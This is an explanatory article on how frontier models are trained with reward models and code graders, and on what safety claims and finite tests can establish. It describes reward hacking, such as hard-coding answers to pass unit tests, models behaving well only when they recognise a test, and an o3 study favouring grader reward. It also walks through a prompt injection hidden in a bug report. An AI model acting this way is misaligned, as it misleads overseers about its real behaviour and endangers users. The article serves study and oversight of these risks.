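# Reward-model training and whether safety claims about single models can govern frontier AI

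## How frontier models are trained on rewards, and what a safety claim about one asserts

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People use them to write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Developers shape their behaviour largely through rewards. A person or a program scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before releasing a model, and sometimes before its own staff use it, the developer tests it and publishes a judgement that it is safe enough.

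Governments, customers and researchers use those judgements but disagree about how far they can rely on them as models become more capable. They also disagree about whether overseers should examine only the model, or also the software around it, the computers it runs on, the terms on which people use it and the company in charge.

### From base model to reward

Training begins with a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word fragment well. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists the training data as public internet content, third-party data, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Because a base model continues whatever text it is given, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers usually correct this by training it on example answers, which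 produces a starting model that responds in roughly the right form.

They then collect preference comparisons. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater, or another AI model working from written principles, picks the better one. Raters generally find it easier to choose between two answers than to score answers consistently out of ten.

From a large stock of these choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual method rests on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

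P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in a hundred should choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so a reward has no natural zero and no pass mark. It ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt, based on the judgments of whoever supplied the comparisons. Concluding that an answer, or a whole model, is safe enough requires a separate standard.

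Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well and lowers the probability of the rest. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probability that the two models give to each answer, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages it over the answers that the model in training produces. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for having one is that the reward model learned from answers of the kind the starting model writes, and its scores for very different answers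 are extrapolation.

The two answers above show what β does. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, so its average reward is 1.5 and it has no penalty. If training makes it give A every time, the reward rises to 2 and the drift is 0.69. With β at 1, the total is then 1.31, which is worse than leaving the model alone. The best policy gives A 73% of the time, for a reward of 1.73 less a penalty of 0.11, or 1.62. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. When the penalty is this weak, training turns a moderate preference into nearly uniform behaviour, even though about a quarter of raters did not share that preference.

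Developers vary this recipe. One well-known alternative, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and fits the main model to the comparisons directly.

### Graders that run code

Reward models suit tasks where quality is a matter of opinion, but with software a computer can check whether a program works. In a typical exercise, the model gets a copy of a software project with a known fault. It runs as an agent, meaning in a loop where it can open and edit files, run commands and read the results. When it stops, a separate program runs unit tests, short checks that feed the code known inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Because no rater takes part, the developer can repeat the exercise more times than any team of raters could score.

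This kind of training now accounts for much of what agents can do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a November 2025 coding agent, on software engineering work that included reviewing code and proposing changes to a project, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*. The company also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Where no test fits the task, as with the quality of a written review, a developer can have another AI model grade the work against a marking scheme. One training run can combine all of these.

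Every grader has gaps. A reward model reproduces its raters' mistakes, and a unit test covers only the cases its author thought of, so code can pass without doing the job. When a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. Developers therefore treat the grader as part of their safety work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons Astra is better aligned (behaves closer to how its developers intend) than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

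### Five kinds of safety claim

At the end of training, the developer has a model and a record of scores. A model-level safety claim is a published assertion that goes beyond this record. It concerns one model's capabilities, tendencies or built-in safeguards, and is offered as a reason to train, use or release that model.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, uses a similar definition but applies it to deployments as well as models. It distinguishes descriptive statements from normative ones. For example, the statement that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test set is descriptive. It becomes a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model can be deployed, that it falls below a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate.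 Read together, the paper's categories and worked examples yield five kinds of claim about a model.

The simplest safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic writes of cyberattacks in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This reports a search that found nothing, and a single convincing demonstration of such a capability would overturn it. The claim's strength depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in general terms in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

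A claim that a model has not crossed a threshold also depends on where the developer sets that threshold. OpenAI wrote of the three GPT-5.6 models: "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." Companies define such thresholds in words. Anthropic's CB-1 level means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means that it could stand in for the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. No test measures either ability directly, so developers have to judge from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes its judgement as holistic. Such judgements can lean towards caution, and OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updated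 thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel weapons.

Threshold claims also go out of date quickly, because each new model needs a new one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi, who reviews many system cards, reports OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model released outside the company to do so.

Other claims concern how often a model does something bad that it is able to do. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares Astra's rate with the previous model's, using one set of tasks and one monitoring setup, and it supports the claim that Astra is better than Sol. Whether the remaining rate is acceptable depends on how many tasks people give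 the model and what it can access while doing them. If use doubles as the rate halves, the number of incidents stays the same.

A claim that a safeguard is adequate is as much about the people who might attack it as about the model. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's claim is partly about classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so a claim of this sort covers more than the model itself.

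The broadest claim is that the remaining risk is low. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes overall that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". It had changed that rating from "very low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing added uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The August risk report breaks the conclusion into numbered claims. Some are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about the controls around them, for example that monitoring and similar measures would probably limit the harm. Another is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The low rating therefore depends on the company's own procedures as well as on the model.

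Vishwarupe and colleagues name one further category, the claim that the tests were sufficient to support a release. All the other kinds of claim depend on it. They complain that outsiders are least able to check the claims with the most at stake, because developers often release the prompts behind an ordinary capability score but publish almost nothing that would let another team repeat the work behind a conclusion about systemic risk.

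### System cards and frontier safety frameworks

Most of these claims appear in a system card (some companies say model card), the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, covers 28 of them from nine developers and puts the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), typical of the company's recent format, has sections on training data, use of the models inside OpenAI, biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. Developers follow no common template. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google published a 14-page model card for that model and a separate 217-page safety and security report. Developers also add to cards after publication. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a different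 model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

A card reports what the developer found, and a frontier safety framework sets out what the developer must then do. The framework is a written policy that ties safeguards to the capability levels the developer's models reach. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to the evaluation non-profit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions under which they would halt a deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven say they will try to elicit a model's full capabilities when they test it.

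OpenAI tests a new model against thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. The company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and meets other conditions.

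When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity under these rules in September 2026, it reported isolating the model more strictly during development, encrypting its saved copies, monitoring everything it did, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. If OpenAI had placed Astra at High instead, the framework would still have required appropriate security controls during development, but it would not have required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm until deployment. Because the threshold claim determines when those safeguards are required, critics want to know what evidence would reverse it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest card, thezvi agrees with the company that its model falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher test result would have changed the verdict.

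### Five levels at which oversight can act

A payments company might use a coding agent to fix faults in its software. A developer would supply the model, and the payments company would control most of the rest of the system. Oversight can act at any of five levels.

| Level | In the example | A control that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained parameters, which the developer hosts | Training to refuse requests for malicious code |
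| System | The model with its file editor, command line, instructions and permissions | A sandbox, or sealed workspace, that limits what the agent can reach |
| Infrastructure | The servers, network and login credentials behind the agent | Credentials that open one project and expire within the hour |
| Deployment conditions | Which engineers use the agent, on which projects, under what supervision | A rule that a person reviews each change before it goes live |
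| Organisation | The managers who adopted the agent and the staff who answer for it | Authority to switch it off, and a duty to investigate failures |

Suppose an attacker attempts a prompt injection by hiding an instruction in a bug report to send a database password to an outside address. The model may ignore the instruction because its developer trained it to. If the model obeys, the sandbox may block the connection, or the agent's credentials may not give it access to the password. A reviewer may also notice something odd in the proposed change. If all of these defenses fail, the damage depends on how quickly someone with the authority to stop the agent hears about it. A claim about the model bears on whether the agent obeys the instruction, but not on whether the payments company gave the agent overly broad credentials.

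Developers already draw some of these distinctions. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI lists safety training against harmful tasks and prompt injection as model-level measures, and sandboxing and adjustable network access as product-level ones. Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The two have identical parameters but differ in the system and the deployment conditions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI divides responsibility along similar lines, asking governments to require that model developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users each secure the systems they control.

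This leaves open where oversight does the most good. There is a strong practical case for overseeing the model, since whatever training puts into it reaches every customer, including those who handle credentials carelessly and have no reviewers. OpenAI calls alignment of the model "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and that alignment and system-level controls matter more as a model gains wider access. In its governance framework, OpenAI also says it thinks monitoring after deployment may address many risks of harmful manipulation, such as covert influence campaigns, better than testing a model before release.

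## What theory says a reward model and a finite test can establish

When a developer calls a model safe, it relies on the graders that shaped the model's behaviour and the tests the model passed. Researchers have worked out limits on what each can support, some from mathematical proofs and others from curves fitted to experiments. All of these limits depend on assumptions that may not hold for a frontier model.

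### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model usually improves answers at first, because the reward model has learned some of what raters like. With enough further training, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Measuring the effect with people is expensive because raters would have to judge new answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,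 then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold scores.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the language model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change it. In both cases the researchers measured how far behaviour had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's average gold score set at zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

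Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how fast it shrinks. For illustration, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning formula. True reward is 1 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.36 near d = 2.7. It falls to 0.98 by d = 5 and returns to its starting level of 0 near d = 7.4. Any further training makes the model worse than the original, even if its proxy score is still rising.

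Random error in the proxy would not normally cause this fall. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus some well-behaved noise, picking high-scoring answers would select some whose scores were inflated by noise along with good ones. True reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training comparisons, the proxy would learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation would then push the language model towards answers longer than any in those comparisons, past the point where extra length helps.

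The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results when they extended n to 60,000. Larger proxies did better, because b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

Developers can use these regularities to avoid optimizing past the peak. They can stop early, and in these experiments the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. They can also collect fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the final true reward, provided that a and b stay constant and the distances add up. In the example above, one run to d = 7.4 gains nothing, while four shorter rounds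 covering the same distance gain about 5.1. The formula must fail for large enough k, because it implies that gains grow without limit as the rounds get shorter.

However, a developer can find the peak only with new human judgements or another measure that training has not used, because the proxy's score does not show it. The experiments also leave out a second source of error, since the gold model stood in for raters whose choices may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could, which limits how far anyone can extend this 2022 result to current systems.

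*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, fitting the logarithmic curve with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one, under which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

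The argument assumes that the true rewards of all possible answers follow a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most the data can do is identify the best of those, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log N. Limiting divergence has a similar effect, because a policy limited to a divergence of K can be about as selective as one that picks the best of e^K answers. Once K passes log M, the data can guide little further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

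To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward they could reach followed the formula closely. The formula implies steeply diminishing returns, since a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker, because growth in proportion to log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers selected from a fixed model's answers instead of training a new model, and they used no human preferences.

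### A proxy that never misleads

A fitted curve describes how a proxy failed in particular experiments. A developer would prefer a proxy that could not fail however hard it was optimised. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random, and a trained language model is one example. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some available change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

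Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan for each room. It sometimes scores two plans equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

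Once the robot is allowed to act at random, the second proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under this proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many situations and actions, if every stochastic policy is available (one that may choose actions at random), an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies identically or include a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a sum over all situations and actions. Each term is the reward for an action in a situation multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps usually counting for less. If two nontrivial rewards rank policies differently, some small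 shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Some policy makes that shift when every probability can vary freely.

The theorem still holds when restricted to policies within a small margin of the best score, or to policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain a region in which every probability can move a little in any direction. Capping a policy's drift from the starting model limits how far it can go wrong but, by the same argument, does not make the proxy unhackable.

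A finite list of policies contains no such region, and the gaps between policies allow a proxy to turn one of the owner's preferences into a tie without reversing any other. Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line, and treats the omission as minor. The theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, and gives a developer no reason to think that training on raters' choices will find it.

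The main objection to the theorem is that its standard is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. A pair counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, yet the possibility that it could would count against a reward for clean dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur.

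*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimisation leaves true reward lower than that policy achieves. On the illustrative curve above, a higher score means lower true reward from d = 2.7 onwards, which is enough to make the pair hackable, but with the starting model as the base policy, hacking in the looser sense begins only at d = 7.4.

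Despite these reservations, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment, so the safety claim depends on that validation.

### What a clean test rules out

Validation often means running the model many times and counting failures. Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n for large n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which applies such bounds to AI agents, traces them to statistical papers of 1934 and 1983.

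Ten thousand clean trials therefore put the upper bound at about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate failures in deployment. By that method, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures over a billion uses. Lowering the upper bound to 3 failures in a billion uses would take a billion clean trials.

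The projection also depends on what counts as a failure. In the same paper's tests, Google's Gemma model failed to refuse in about 14% of its outputs. The projected number of incidents for Gemma changes greatly depending on whether all of those outputs count as failures or only the ones a grader judged harmful.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that these figures do not make testing hopeless. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, asks how far a test with no failures should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a model has a given failure rate or that it has half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, raises the odds of the safer hypothesis by a factor of almost 14. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises them by a factor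 of only about 1.3.

Tests of ordinary size can thus provide much evidence about common failures but little about rare ones. By Kaur's figures, if the worse rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that it is the true rate. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about dangers this rare instead of building larger benchmarks.

Testing by skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a test campaign that would draw harm from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from an acceptably safe one once in ten. If the campaign draws out no harm, that single result is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a passive benchmark designed to detect a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The campaign is informative because its two success rates are so different. An attack that works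 equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however often it succeeds.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Ten thousand prompts made by rewording a hundred requests may amount to little more than a hundred trials, which would raise the upper bound from 0.03% to about 3%. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles.

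The bound can fail if the inputs change after testing. Suppose a model always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the inputs the testers draw from. Ten thousand trials have about a 90% chance of missing it. If attackers discover the weakness after release and send enough of these requests to make up 1 in 1,000 of a billion uses, the model will fail a million times. That is more than three times the maximum the testers calculated, even though their arithmetic was correct.

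The bound on a model's failure rate does not hold if the model behaves differently under test, even if the inputs stay the same. The trials then measure how often it fails when it recognises a test, and adding more trials makes that estimate more precise without measuring how often it fails otherwise. Evaluators have begun to measure this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness.

### Forecasting rare failures

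Some researchers have tried to get more from each trial than a pass or a fail. A model's outputs vary, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. They estimate this either by sampling many outputs or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

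Small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. But much of the risk usually comes from a few queries whose chance of producing a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, is unusually high, and a larger set of queries tends to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability in a set, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

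Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk at 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Forecasts for the single riskiest query underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most because they give a developer false confidence.

The method has two main limits. Jones and colleagues checked it only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a billion uses is 100,000 times as many as 10,000 trials. They believe the forecasts would extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the forecasts do not account for the change of inputs described above, although they acknowledge that real adversaries adapt.

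Other methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, collects harmful answers from them, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If an unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method estimates the risk for a given query but not how often users will send it.

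Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over queries instead. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, produces similar prompts and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but applied the method to excessively long or repetitive output, not to help with dangerous tasks. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment, because the prompts come from a mathematical procedure and not from users.

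Another idea is to test separately each step that must go wrong before harm occurs, then multiply the failure rates. Three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred attempts would all fail once in a million, but only if their failures are independent, and an attack that defeats one safeguard might defeat all three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites an earlier proof that without some assumption about how failures are related, testing the parts gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system.

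### Two readings of good test behaviour

All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves on a specified set of inputs. They do not show why it behaves well on the rest of that set, and the reason affects what it will do on inputs outside the set.

Training may have taught a coding agent that has passed every test so far to pursue its developers' intended goal of working software, or to pursue a high score by any route the grader accepts. As long as only working software scores well, either kind of agent writes working software. Reinforcement learning cannot separate the two, because it strengthens actions that score well and both agents take the same actions.

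More tests of the same kind do not help. On Kaur's account, a result is evidence to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Here a clean result is equally probable under both, so no number of clean results changes the odds.

The two agents behave differently only when the action that scores highest is not the one that best serves the goal. Suppose the unit tests for a sorting program use just three lists. An agent pursuing the score could store the three correct answers and get full marks without sorting anything. A developer who noticed this gap would add more lists. The remaining gaps are mostly unnoticed, and a safety test that uses the same grader has the same gaps. If the agent can also tell when it is being tested, an agent pursuing the score might behave well only during tests.

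Both descriptions are simplifications. A trained network may have some habits tied to the intended goal and others tied to the score, and the mix can change during training. In one experimental setting, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers have to create cases where the score and the intention conflict. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The researchers gave the o3 model conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward, and found that it increasingly favoured what the grader would reward as training went on.

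## How the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another

Even a model shown to pursue exactly the goals its developers intended could help a criminal who did not reveal what the work was for. It could also gain dangerous abilities after its safety tests if someone gave it better tools or more computing time. Critics of model-level safety claims have based a separate argument on each possibility. The best reply to both arguments concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot control how such a model is used after release, so the only safeguards it can provide are those built into the model.

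### Missing context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by examining a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use the model. They published this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails aimed at a particular person. Such an email might warn the recipient about a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment. An honest colleague could send the same words, because the malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the attacker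 doesn't need to show the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop legitimate uses such as marketing.

A more capable model would have the same problem. Suppose one in a thousand requests for an urgent work email comes from an attacker, and attackers word their requests the same way everyone else does. The chance that a given request is malicious stays at one in a thousand, however well the model reasons. Refusing every request would turn away 999 legitimate users for each attacker. To tell attackers from legitimate users, the model would need information from outside the request.

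Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They also apply it to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so the only sure way to prevent a model from helping would be to have it refuse to assist with any bioengineering. Their argument relied partly on a judgement that the models of early 2024 mainly offered information already on the internet, while the difficult work lay in the laboratory. That judgement became less secure in 2025, when Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training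 to obtain or produce such weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites this statement in explaining its own work on biological risk. If a model can guide a novice through the difficult steps, its developer has more reason to have it refuse such requests, even if some come from legitimate biologists.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing anything about the user. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less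 than blocking all emails would.

Missing context therefore does not by itself show that a safeguard belongs outside the model. A developer also has to compare the harm that a blanket refusal would prevent with the legitimate use it would block, and the result can differ from one kind of output to another.

For most misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting the main defences where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner can inspect the link in a phishing email, which the model never saw, and it works equally well on phishing emails that people write. They also want companies that host models to review past account activity for signs of misuse. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may have evidence from an attack that has already happened, whereas a model usually has to judge each request as it arrives. They consider it pointless to test whether someone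 can misuse a model, because someone always can. They would keep red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but use it to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do.

These defences have drawbacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Convincing fake video, for example, forces everyone to change how they decide what to believe. The defences also leave gaps. Email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but a new kind of attack may have no comparable defence, and nobody can review accounts when attackers run a model on their own computers.

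Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that the essay made important points but drew too general a conclusion. He argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Finding the best place for each takes skill and care, and he thinks blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful.

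The essay's exceptions support him, because if developers should train models to refuse requests for child abuse images, safety is at least sometimes a property of the model. Similarly, a regulator checks whether a drug is toxic before approving it, and a doctor later checks whether it suits a particular patient. The doctor has context that the regulator lacks, but that is a poor reason to stop testing drugs for toxicity.

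An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reports a related argument for working on the model, which is that outputs harmful in themselves are cheapest to prevent during development. The essay nonetheless calls many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling. It raises the concern that each company will reduce the hazards in its own component without anyone checking whether people come to less harm. It cites the response to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levee.

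The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning and red teaming models are useful, and O'Keefe says that many measures belong outside the model. But Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences against misuse outside the model unless there is a special reason not to, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

### What changes when the model is an agent

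In the phishing example, the model writes one email and sees nothing else. A current agent might also build the web page, prepare the attachment, send the message and read the replies. An agent that does all of this can see the harmful part, so its developer can train it to refuse when it finds a page that imitates a bank's login screen, which hardly affects marketers.

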